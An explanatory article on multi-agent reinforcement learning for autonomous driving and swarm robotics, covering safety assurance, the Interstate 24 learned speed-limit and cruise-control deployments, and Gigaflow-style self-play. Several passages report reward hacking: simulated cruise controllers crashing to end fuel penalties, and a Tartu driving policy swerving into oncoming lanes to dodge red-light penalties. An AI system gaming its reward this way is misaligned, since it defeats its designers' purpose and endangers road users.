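# Learned multi-agent controllers in autonomous driving and swarm robotics: safety requirements and how well research benchmarks match them

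## Multi-agent learning, and what safety, reliability and assurance mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a car, a drone, a warehouse robot or an overhead sign that sets a speed limit. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. Researchers are developing such policies for road vehicles and for swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages, without a central controller. In both settings, much of the difficulty comes from the other machines and people nearby, and a bad action can injure someone or block a street.

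### The stochastic game

The usual mathematical model is the stochastic game. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced it decades before anyone trained a neural network to drive. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, build it from these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment (for traffic, the position and speed of every vehicle), with probabilities for where the game starts and some states that end it;
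- for each agent, a set of actions;
- for each agent, a reward function, which yields a number after every step;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the state is now s and the agents' actions, taken together, are a = (a₁, …, aₙ).

All the agents act at the same moment, and the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Each agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

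G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step from now is worth 9.

Most of what follows uses one small example. Two cars, A and B, reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes earns 10 for crossing, and the other crosses a step later for a return of 9. If both wait, they earn nothing and choose again. If both go, they collide, each receives −100 and the game ends.

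The bridge has two good outcomes, A first or B first. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that neither car could do better by changing only its own behaviour. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Shapley with the first proof that such equilibria exist, for two players with opposed rewards, and Fink with extending it to many players and any rewards. But the existence of an equilibrium doesn't determine which car goes first. If the cars pick different equilibria, they either crash or both wait.

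Real robots also do not see the whole state; a car, for example, cannot see behind a truck. The partially observable version of the game therefore gives each agent its own incomplete or noisy observations, and the agent's policy acts on the history of those observations. This makes the problem far harder. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that finding the best policies for a team with a common reward takes essentially doubly exponential computation in the worst case. Practical methods are therefore designed to find good policies, not necessarily the best ones.

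### Learning while the others learn

From A's point of view, B is part of the environment. Suppose B goes with probability q. If A goes, its expected return is 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. When B is timid and q is 0.05, going is worth 4.5 to A. When B has grown bolder and q is 0.5, the same action is worth −45. The bridge has not changed at all. In general, the transition probabilities that A experiences are those of the game, averaged over what B might do:

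T_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B) × π_B(a_B | s), summed over B's actions a_B

Here π_B is B's policy. While B learns, π_B changes, and T_A changes with it. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It disappears if B stops learning. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that agents with fixed policies are effectively part of the environment, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem.

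Many algorithms learn from stored experience, which non-stationarity makes outdated as other agents change their behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a chess learner that keeps practising an opening that once won, because the old wins are still in memory after its opponent has found the reply. Non-stationarity also rules out most theoretical guarantees. The known proofs that multi-agent training converges cover restricted games, in some cases with only two agents and two actions each, so for a highway or a drone swarm the evidence has to come from tests of the finished policy.

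A single central policy that commands every agent would avoid this problem, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has six actions, three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. Cars would also have to exchange their camera and sensor data in real time, which Albrecht and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. The usual form gives each agent a policy network, called the actor, that takes only that agent's observations as input. During training, a second network, called the critic, estimates the expected return and may use every agent's observations and actions. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the training algorithm makes that action more likely. After training, engineers discard the critic and each agent runs only its actor.

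Amato notes that nobody has formally defined centralised training for decentralised execution, and counts any method that trains with information the agents will lack in operation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, calls it the dominant approach and finds it well suited to swarms and autonomous vehicles, provided that central infrastructure exists during training. The benefit of the extra information is less clear than the approach's popularity suggests. Amato reports that centralised critics are in theory equivalent to separate ones under mild assumptions, and that in experiments they often perform about the same and sometimes worse.

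### Shared policies

Many systems give every agent the same network, which is called parameter sharing. The network learns from all the agents' experience and need not grow as agents join. The agents still behave differently as long as they observe different things. Self-play also avoids training a separate network for each agent, because the other agents in training are copies of the policy being trained.

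The bridge example shows how sharing a policy can go wrong. The two cars get the same observation in mirror image, so if their shared policy always gives the same action for the same observation, they either both go and crash or both wait forever. The best shared policy therefore chooses at random. With the rewards above, it lets each car go with a probability of about 5.5% at every step. This earns an average return of roughly 3.5, against 10 and 9 for cars with an agreed order, and ends in a collision about once in 35 meetings. These collisions happen even when training succeeds, because this policy earns the highest return a shared policy can, despite the −100 penalty for a crash. A larger penalty makes collisions rarer and the wait longer, but no finite penalty brings the best shared policy's collision rate to zero.

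Engineers can give agents an agreed order by adding an index number to each agent's observation. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) does this for simulated vehicles. One network controls all the vehicles, and their index numbers allow them to act differently from one another. The paper acknowledges that sharing a network could reduce performance but reports no such loss in its simulations. The network also receives the position, speed and lane of every other vehicle, which a car in open traffic would not have. Albrecht and colleagues are more cautious about index numbers because one network may lack the capacity to represent several distinct strategies.

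### Safety, reliability and assurance

A high return therefore does not prove safety, which is easily confused with reliability and assurance. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements.

Suppose ten robots carry boxes up and down a narrow corridor, and each stops whenever another robot is within a metre. Two of them soon meet head-on and stop. Each is now within a metre of the other, so neither moves again, and the rest get stuck behind them. The robots are safe as far as collisions go, but their reliability is close to zero because they no longer deliver boxes. Without the stopping rule, they might deliver every box on time but occasionally injure someone.

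Assurance concerns what people can show about a system. Suppose the staff separate the robots after every jam, restart them, and count 300 meetings without a collision. If the true collision rate were 1 in 100 meetings, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 300 meetings. The robots may be much safer than that, but the count alone is not enough to show it. Stronger confidence would require many more meetings, or an argument based on the robots' speed, brakes and sensors. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

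Learning makes a safety argument harder to build. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2023) points out that reinforcement learning is a random process and by itself gives no assurance that the agents will not harm people, equipment or themselves. Riley writes a simplified model of the task, derives constraints from it by formal verification (mathematical proof that a model meets its requirements), and holds the agents to those constraints during and after learning. In three navigation case studies, the resulting policies met their safety and functional requirements. The proof covers only the simplified model, so how well it applies to real robots depends on how accurate the model is.

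### Conditions, stops and common causes

Any claim of safety or reliability holds only under certain conditions. For automated vehicles, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and surroundings in which the system is meant to work. For the corridor robots, it might be a dry, level floor and a top speed of 1 metre per second. The description of the surroundings ought to include the other agents, and in particular how many copies of the same controller may meet, because that was the condition that made the robots fail.

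The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. A car with a failed sensor might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. This is usually sensible for one vehicle. The corridor robots also reach a stable stop every time, but if the corridor is a fire escape route, ten stopped robots are a hazard because they obstruct people trying to leave.

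A common-cause failure is one cause that makes many units fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day. If breakdowns are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 10⁻³⁰. If a faulty software update stops every robot on one day in 1,000, that chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Fleets, meaning many vehicles or robots run by one operator, face this risk because their units usually run the same software. When agents share a policy, a flaw in the network is present in every agent.

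Learned controllers also face a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on real hardware. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put learned speed-limit controllers on a Tennessee highway and name some of the gap's sources in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Speed Limit Control System*. A simulator provides the state of traffic immediately and exactly, while physical systems introduce delays and errors, and real roads have varied drivers, vehicles and weather.

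A small sensor delay can cause a collision. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor, each moving at 1 metre per second, and are set to brake at 2 metres per second squared when they are 1 metre apart. Each needs 0.25 metres to stop, so a simulator without delay shows them stopping half a metre apart. If the real distance sensors report 0.3 seconds late, the gap shrinks by 0.6 metres before either robot brakes. The robots then collide because they need a combined 0.5 metres to stop and have only 0.4 metres left.

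### Three ways to belong to a multi-agent system

Controllers can end up sharing a road or a corridor by different routes, and the route affects which evidence is worth having.

Some controllers are trained with other learners. Zhang and colleagues trained eight speed-limit controllers together in simulation, with one shared policy, and later ran that policy on 67 controllers in the field. Self-play policies are also in this group. These policies have at least been trained with other agents that adapt, but only in particular numbers and of particular kinds, so going from eight controllers to 67 requires separate evidence.

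Other controllers train alone and are then deployed in large numbers. During training, the other road users are absent, follow a script, or replay recorded trips. In the bridge example, a car trained against drivers who always wait learns to go and earns 10, while a car trained against drivers who always go learns to wait and earns 9. Each earns the most possible against its training partners. But two copies of the first car collide when they meet on the bridge, and two copies of the second never cross. Testing a single car with its training partners would not have revealed either failure.

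The remaining controllers are scripted and deployed in large numbers, like those of the corridor robots, which follow a hand-written one-metre rule. Because these controllers don't learn, their record is not evidence about training. They can still deadlock, block an exit or fail together after an update, and so could a learned fleet with the same stopping rule or update system. Some commercial fleets' training methods are not public, so it is certain only that many copies operate on public streets at the same time.

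## Learned speed limits and cruise control on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee, carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic in the morning rush hour. Researchers have used two kinds of learned controller there. One, whose agents were trained together, sets the speed limits on overhead signs. The other, which was trained alone, adjusted the cruise control of up to 100 cars during one week in November 2022. Roadside cameras recorded traffic while each was in use.

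### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

A variable speed limit system lowers the posted limit upstream of a queue so that drivers slow down before they reach it. The Tennessee Department of Transportation launched its system in June 2023, according to the department's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*. At first, hand-written rules kept the posted limits close to the measured speed of traffic. On 8 March 2024, a policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) began setting the limits on the 67 sign gantries, which cover 17 miles of road in both directions. Zhang and colleagues, who built the policy, call this the first field deployment of MARL for variable speed limits.

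All the gantries share this policy, and every 30 seconds each agent receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed and the occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is over the sensor) near its own sign;
- the same two measurements for the next sign upstream;
- the speed that the system has just chosen for the next sign downstream.

The policy then selects 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each sign in turn, starting with the one furthest downstream and working upstream. This provides the agreed order that the two cars on the one-lane bridge lacked. The order also suits the task, because a queue forms downstream and the warning has to travel back towards approaching drivers.

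The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic, the safety term rewards a gradual reduction in speed upstream of the queue, and the mobility term rewards a high limit when traffic allows it. No term measures collisions, so the agents learned to post sensible warnings, which the designers expected to prevent crashes.

Training used a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road with eight speed limit signs and a busy on-ramp. A queue formed in heavy traffic during the first simulated hour and cleared as traffic lightened in the second. The designers assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although each driver who obeys also slows the drivers stuck behind.

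The training algorithm was Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO), which Zhang and colleagues chose for its stability and because it has few settings to tune. It is the multi-agent form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy gains from changing in a single update. For each action taken in training, PPO computes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and the advantage A, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic had estimated. It then maximises the average of

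min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number, often 0.2. Suppose a sign showed 40 mph with probability 0.30 and this worked better than expected. Raising the probability to 0.36 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Small steps are useful when agents learn side by side, because each agent's neighbours then change less between updates.

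The designers next simulated the policy on the full westbound road, with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and various rates of driver compliance. This test partly justifies the jump from eight agents to 67, because the real road has 34 signs in one direction and 33 in the other, and each sign responds only to its neighbours. The deployed system is therefore effectively two separate chains, each about as long as the one simulated.

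The team then ran open-loop tests, in which the policy received live sensor data from the highway but drivers still saw the older algorithm's speed limits. The team examined the limits the policy would have posted. Whenever these were unsatisfactory, it revised the rules around the policy and tested again. Such tests can expose absurd outputs, but only closed-loop control could show how drivers would react to the policy's limits, because those limits would then appear on the road and affect the traffic the policy measures next.

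### Invalid action masking and the other guards

US standards for road signs allow a drop of at most 10 mph between successive signs that warn of slowing traffic. Signs reading 70, 60 and 50 comply, while 70, 50 and 30 do not. The safety reward encourages compliance but cannot guarantee it, for the same reason that no finite crash penalty made the bridge safe. The deployed system therefore uses invalid action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy makes its selection. If a_down is the speed chosen for the next sign downstream, the mask removes every action a for which

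a > a_down + 10

Suppose the next sign downstream will show 30 mph, and the policy gives the five speeds probabilities of 10%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from slowest to fastest. The mask leaves only 30 and 40 mph, and their probabilities, scaled up to total 100%, become 25% and 75%. If this sign shows 40 mph, the next one upstream can show at most 50, and so on, so the limit needs four signs, or about two miles, to return to 70. In the direction of travel, the limit can rise by any amount, even from 30 to 70 mph between consecutive signs, because drivers may speed up as soon as the road clears.

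Three further guards can change the speed after the policy has selected it:

- Speed matching prevents limits that are far from the actual speed of traffic. If the policy selects 30 mph while traffic moves at 47, the sign shows 50, provided that the next sign downstream allows it. If the policy selects 70 on a crowded road, the guard again substitutes the measured speed, rounded up to a multiple of ten.
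- The maximum-limit guard prevents a sign from exceeding the legal limit for its stretch of road, which is 55 or 65 mph in places and may be lower during roadworks.
- The debounce guard prevents a single sign from showing a higher speed than both its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50, which would tell drivers to speed up and then slow down again within a mile.

The published descriptions of the debounce guard differ. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that sets the middle sign to the lower of its neighbours' speeds, so the three signs read 30, 30, 50. The later paper uses the higher speed, so they read 30, 50, 50. Both versions remove the bounce, but they show drivers different speeds, so a safety case would have to state which one is running.

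The guards also leave gaps. Speed matching acts only when the policy selects 30 or 70 mph, so a sign could show 60 above traffic moving at 20 if the next sign downstream shows at least 50. Under the published equations, the order of the corrections can leave a 15 mph step between signs. A sign selected to show 60 can drop to a legal maximum of 55 after the sign before it has settled on 70. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them, and human operators monitor the road.

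### How well the signs warned drivers

Between March and September 2024 the system made about 35 million decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of them took effect without an override. That figure excludes signs with a legal maximum below 70 mph, where the policy often selects 70 in light traffic and the maximum-limit guard lowers it. The share falls in peak hours, when the choice of speed matters most.

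| Decisions posted without an override | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Even these percentages understate how often the hard rules affect the outcome, because they count masked choices as the policy's own. They also measure how often the policy agrees with the rules, not how safe it is, so a policy that displayed 70 mph all night on an empty road would score close to 100%.

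The accuracy of the warnings provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues used 276 cameras along about four miles of the road to reconstruct traffic speeds on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, then traced simulated cars through them. Whenever a car fell below 30 mph between two signs, they checked whether the first sign had shown 30 as the car passed. The learned policy had given this warning in 88.6% of cases. The older rule-based algorithm, which ran only in the background on the same mornings, would have given it in 74.4%. False warnings were similarly rare, at 1.6% for the learned policy and 1.7% for the older algorithm. The learned policy's signs may have influenced the traffic on which the older algorithm was scored, but few drivers obeyed the signs, so this effect was probably small.

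The policy still missed about one slowdown in nine, and much of this was because the sensors report 90-second averages. When the researchers fed the policy camera data instead, it caught 94.0% of slowdowns. The measured rate also depended on the evaluation data, and the same policy appeared to catch 98.0% when judged by the roadside radar alone.

The policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. On average, its signs responded in under a minute, while the older algorithm took 2.15 minutes and the traffic centre took more than nine minutes to log the event. Some of the centre's staff now take an unusual speed limit as a hint that something has happened and turn a camera towards the location.

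### What the crash figures support

Zhang and colleagues report preliminary results that crashes fell by 26% and secondary crashes, those caused by an earlier crash, by 50%. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and split crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning that it showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old sensor data through the algorithm to determine when a sign would have been active.

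Crashes fell 14% when the signs were active, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, and rose 12% when they were inactive, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% reduction appears to be the sum of these two changes, on the assumption that crashes under active signs would also have risen by 12% without the system. Even then, the reduction would be about 24%, and the assumption is doubtful because crashes in queues and crashes on a clear road have different causes. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

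Chance could also account for part of the result. The 14% fall corresponds to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next. If crashes are independent and the risk did not change, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger fall in secondary crashes, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

None of these results isolates the effect of the learned policy. It ran for only the last three and a half months of the second year, so hand-written rules controlled the signs for more than 70% of that year. The road was also changing. The U.S. Department of Transportation (U.S. DOT, 2026) lists emergency pull-offs, longer ramps, new traffic signals and lane control signs among the measures TDOT introduced between 2018 and 2025 as part of the same project. The pull-offs alone might reduce secondary crashes, since they get damaged cars out of the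 traffic lanes.

Later evaluations have not separated these causes. Roads & Bridges' *Tennessee DOT Smart Corridor Sees Decline in Crashes* (2024) gives TDOT's own figure of 8.5% fewer crashes with deaths or injuries on a 28-mile stretch in the first year, but that year was again mostly under the older rules. U.S. DOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14% reduction in crashes from a year and a half of data. But the system it evaluates includes the lane control signs, and the evaluation is still a before-and-after comparison.

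Speed limit signs have reduced crashes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian evaluation in which injury crashes fell by 18%. On part of Interstate 95 in Virginia, rates of fatal and injury crashes fell by 22%, according to U.S. DOT's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). If Zhang and colleagues are right that theirs was the first MARL system deployed in the field, neither result came from MARL. The Tennessee signs therefore plausibly prevent crashes, but how much the learning adds is unknown.

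A direct test would switch between the two algorithms at random, week by week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crashes, researchers would need roughly 1,500 crashes under each algorithm. About 16 crashes a month happen while the signs are active, so the test would take more than 15 years. For the foreseeable future, the case for the learned policy over the old rules depends on its better warnings and on the assumption that better warnings prevent crashes.

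### One hundred cars with learned cruise control

The November 2022 test aimed instead to save fuel by smoothing the stop-and-go waves that form in dense traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 cars of three makes, each with its own on-board controller. Only some of these controllers were learned. A central server combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data about three minutes old, and sent target speeds over the mobile phone network.

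In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe the learned controller, which ran on Nissan Rogues. They trained it with single-agent PPO in a one-lane simulator, where the front car replayed a recorded drive on Interstate 24, followed by one learning car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The controller therefore trained without other learning cars before it ran on many cars, which did not communicate directly with one another.

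The reward in the first version penalized fuel use and hard acceleration at every step, and the simulated cars learned to crash because a crash ended the penalties. Adding a constant bonus for each step did not stop the crashes. They disappeared in a third version, which also counted the fuel used by the following cars and ran for longer. That version still kept the largest gap it could, so the designers added a small penalty for large gaps.

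The controller used on the road changed two settings of the car's factory cruise control: the maximum speed and the following gap, with three gap options of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It did not brake or accelerate directly, and the factory system still used its own radar to keep the distance to the car in front. After complaints from test drivers, the team also limited the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always to between 20 and 73 mph.

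*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related controller that commanded acceleration directly and needed its own safety guard. The guard braked hard whenever the estimated time to collision, calculated with a deliberately exaggerated value for the car's own speed, fell to six seconds. In simulated traffic with many waves, the controller saved over 15% of fuel when 4% of vehicles used it. The cruise-control version had less control over acceleration but ran on many more cars and kept their factory safety systems.

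Every car had a human driver from a pool of 170 that the project had recruited and trained. The problems logged that week suggest that this was a sensible precaution. On Monday, when five cars tried the learned controller, the requested speed jumped to 59 mph during a full stop. Rain cancelled the main test on Tuesday. On Wednesday, with more than 80 cars running the controller, some classified eastbound stretches as westbound, and the server went offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all. On Friday, 100 cars ran with no problems in the log. The server faults were common-cause failures, but their consequences were limited because each car still had its factory cruise control and a driver.

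Jang and colleagues found that traffic close behind the controlled cars varied less in speed and burned less fuel at any given moment than traffic further back. They acknowledge that they can't know what the same traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Traffic differs too much from day to day to simply compare days with and without those cars, and the only day without them in the main test was the rainy Tuesday.

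The fuel result is also weak because traffic close behind the controlled cars was slower, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car burning 1.0 gram a second at 20 metres per second uses 50 grams per kilometre, while one burning 0.9 grams a second at 16 metres per second uses 56. Jang and colleagues report an energy saving of about 9%, but that figure comes from simulation.

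The test also does not show that learning was necessary. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a single car in the same experiment that used a controller derived from equations. Speed variance over the 1.4 kilometres behind it was 50% lower than in front, although the oscillations returned after about 600 metres. This result comes from one car on one morning, but the comparison with traffic in front is more direct than any available for the learned fleet.

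The week of driving was too short to provide much evidence of safety. The fleet drove about 22,750 miles, and US police record roughly one crash per half a million vehicle miles, so an ordinary group of drivers would most likely have covered the same distance without a crash.

### Why these deployments were acceptable

The case for allowing these controllers on a public road depended mostly on their limited outputs and very little on what the networks had learned. Each sign could show only five speeds, so engineers could check by hand every combination of speeds on two neighbouring signs against the 10 mph rule. The cruise controller could choose only a speed within a narrow band and one of three gaps to the car ahead.

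The hard rules were outside the networks, so they applied even when a network's output was poor. They are also simple. Most just cap or replace a number, whereas the barrier-function filters used on small cars calculate a correction from how the vehicle moves. Anyone can inspect such rules without understanding the network, and doing so reveals the gaps in the speed-matching guard.

People were also still driving the cars, so they could see brake lights ahead if a sign missed a slowdown, and they could brake if a cruise controller requested the wrong speed. An error rate of one in nine is therefore tolerable for a warning sign, but it would be disastrous for a system that had to do the braking itself.

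These protections also limit the benefits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that speed matching rules out more ambitious ways of breaking up traffic waves. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) models a 5.6-kilometre stretch of the same road and estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the recorded delay. To pursue that gain, the signs would sometimes have to show speeds well below those of the surrounding traffic, and drivers would have to obey a limit they could see no reason for.

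## Driving policies trained by self-play

On Interstate 24, people and factory cruise-control systems did the braking. A policy that drives the whole car has to handle emergencies itself, and learning this by trial and error takes more near-crashes than anyone could safely collect on real roads. Self-play produces these near-crashes in simulation because the copies of the policy drive badly at first and often endanger one another.

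### How Gigaflow works

Much of the recent work builds on Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. There are no camera images. Road users are rectangles that move over a map, and training repeats this cycle:

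1. Each new episode places road users at random on a map of a fictional town and gives each a destination, with up to three waypoints on the way.
2. Each road user receives its own speed and steering angle, the nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 others. It does not receive the others' destinations.
3. One shared network chooses an action for every road user. An action combines one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration.
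4. The simulator moves everyone forward by 0.3 seconds, checks for collisions and calculates the rewards.
5. After 128 of these steps, PPO updates the network.

Because one network controls every agent, the processors can calculate about 2.6 million actions in a single batch. The network learns almost nothing from most driving, which is uneventful, so the system discards the roughly 80% of samples whose advantage is close to zero. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving. It takes less than ten days and costs under $8,000 at public cloud prices.

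The reward has nine parts. It pays 1 for each waypoint and penalises collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing a stop line on red, among other things. For every driver in every episode, the simulator draws new random weights for most of these parts. A collision at a speed of v metres per second, for example, costs

α + 0.1v

where α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most careful driver 4 and the most reckless only 1, which a single waypoint makes up for. The network receives its own driver's weights as an input, so it learns many driving styles, but it never receives anyone else's. Some drivers are worse still: up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The random weights also help with the symmetry that troubled the two cars on the one-lane bridge, because copies with different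 weights or sizes can act differently in the same position.

Gigaflow had to limit red lights to ten seconds because its agents discount later rewards, so longer waits give them more incentive to run the light. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of a waypoint from 1 to about 0.97. Leaving aside the risk of a crash, a driver gains by running the light if the penalty is less than 0.03. With a two-minute wait, the waypoint's value would fall to 0.67, and any driver whose penalty was below 0.33 would gain by running the light.

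Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on the CARLA driving benchmark, which uses simulated towns, and on nuPlan and Waymax, which use recorded street scenes. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. In Waymax it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the team judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. CARLA is a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar roads than the other two, because Gigaflow's training maps are stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA's towns.

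### What the 17.5 years measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that a Gigaflow vehicle drives for an average of 17.5 years between incidents, where a year means 8,766 hours of driving. An incident is any collision or departure from the road, however minor. The vehicle covers just over 3 million kilometres in that time, which implies an average speed of about 20 kilometres per hour.

The team changed the simulation for this measurement. Each world contained 50 vehicles, all driven by the same policy on one cautious setting, with the collision weight at its maximum. It removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, restored regular traffic lights and added a 10-centimetre margin to the vehicle sizes that the policy perceives. The policy acted 15 times a second, up from about three in training. Every vehicle was at least 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians or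 cyclists.

The figure measures how reliably copies of one careful policy avoid each other when they know exactly where everyone is. This is a demanding test of consistency, since a small flaw would show up over millions of kilometres. But the two cars on the bridge would pass it with any agreed order, however odd, as long as they never met a driver who used a different one. The test also involves no sensor errors, mechanical faults or people, so the paper's comparison with the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers is a poor guide to relative safety.

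Even at face value, the number is less reassuring for a fleet than for a single car, because a thousand such cars driving around the clock would have an incident about every six days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the result as evidence of a robust traffic simulator, and they say claims about the physical world must wait until someone transfers such a policy to real vehicles.

### An attempt for the streets of Tartu

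Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, want to do that in their own city. Their August 2026 paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describes their progress in simulation. They followed Gigaflow's approach but trained in the open-source simulator PufferDrive on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They tried two small networks, a Deep Sets model that condenses each list of nearby objects into a summary and a Transformer that compares the objects with one another.

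| | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Network parameters | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 6 million |
| CARLA score, Leaderboard routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA score, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA score, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

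This large gap does not show that Gigaflow's results fail to replicate. The Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, none of it in CARLA's towns. CARLA's score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. The Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules, taking wrong turns and getting stuck.

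Some of the rule-breaking was reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The simulated cruise controllers that crashed to end their fuel penalties were an earlier example. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and it penalizes any car that touches the line. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing the end of the line to enter the junction.

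The published weights suggest why this trick was worthwhile. In the test settings, the penalty is 1 for crossing a red line and at most about 0.25 a second for driving against the direction of a lane. Two seconds on the wrong side of the road therefore incur a smaller penalty than running the light, although they would be more dangerous for a real car. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations and attribute 16% to this trick. Most of the rest came from a difference in definitions, since CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. They can't explain why Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, because as far as they know it modelled the lights in much the same way. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

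Other rules had no reward. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the team treated both as yield lines and left the policy to learn yielding on its own. They then tested it in 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a yield line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the policy appears to decide who goes first without using them.

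When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of tests, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85%. A pedestrian may not consider a car that passes close behind to be yielding. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they could not hesitate or step back.

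The policies also relied too heavily on other drivers to cooperate. When the Transformer overtook a vehicle in CARLA and met oncoming traffic, both cars sometimes braked in time and then stood facing each other indefinitely. In Waymax, about one failure in nine began when the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. The last tenth of training showed a similar pattern. At least one driver had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of drivers would include one. The other driver's collision weight made little difference, so careful drivers had limited ability to avoid careless ones.

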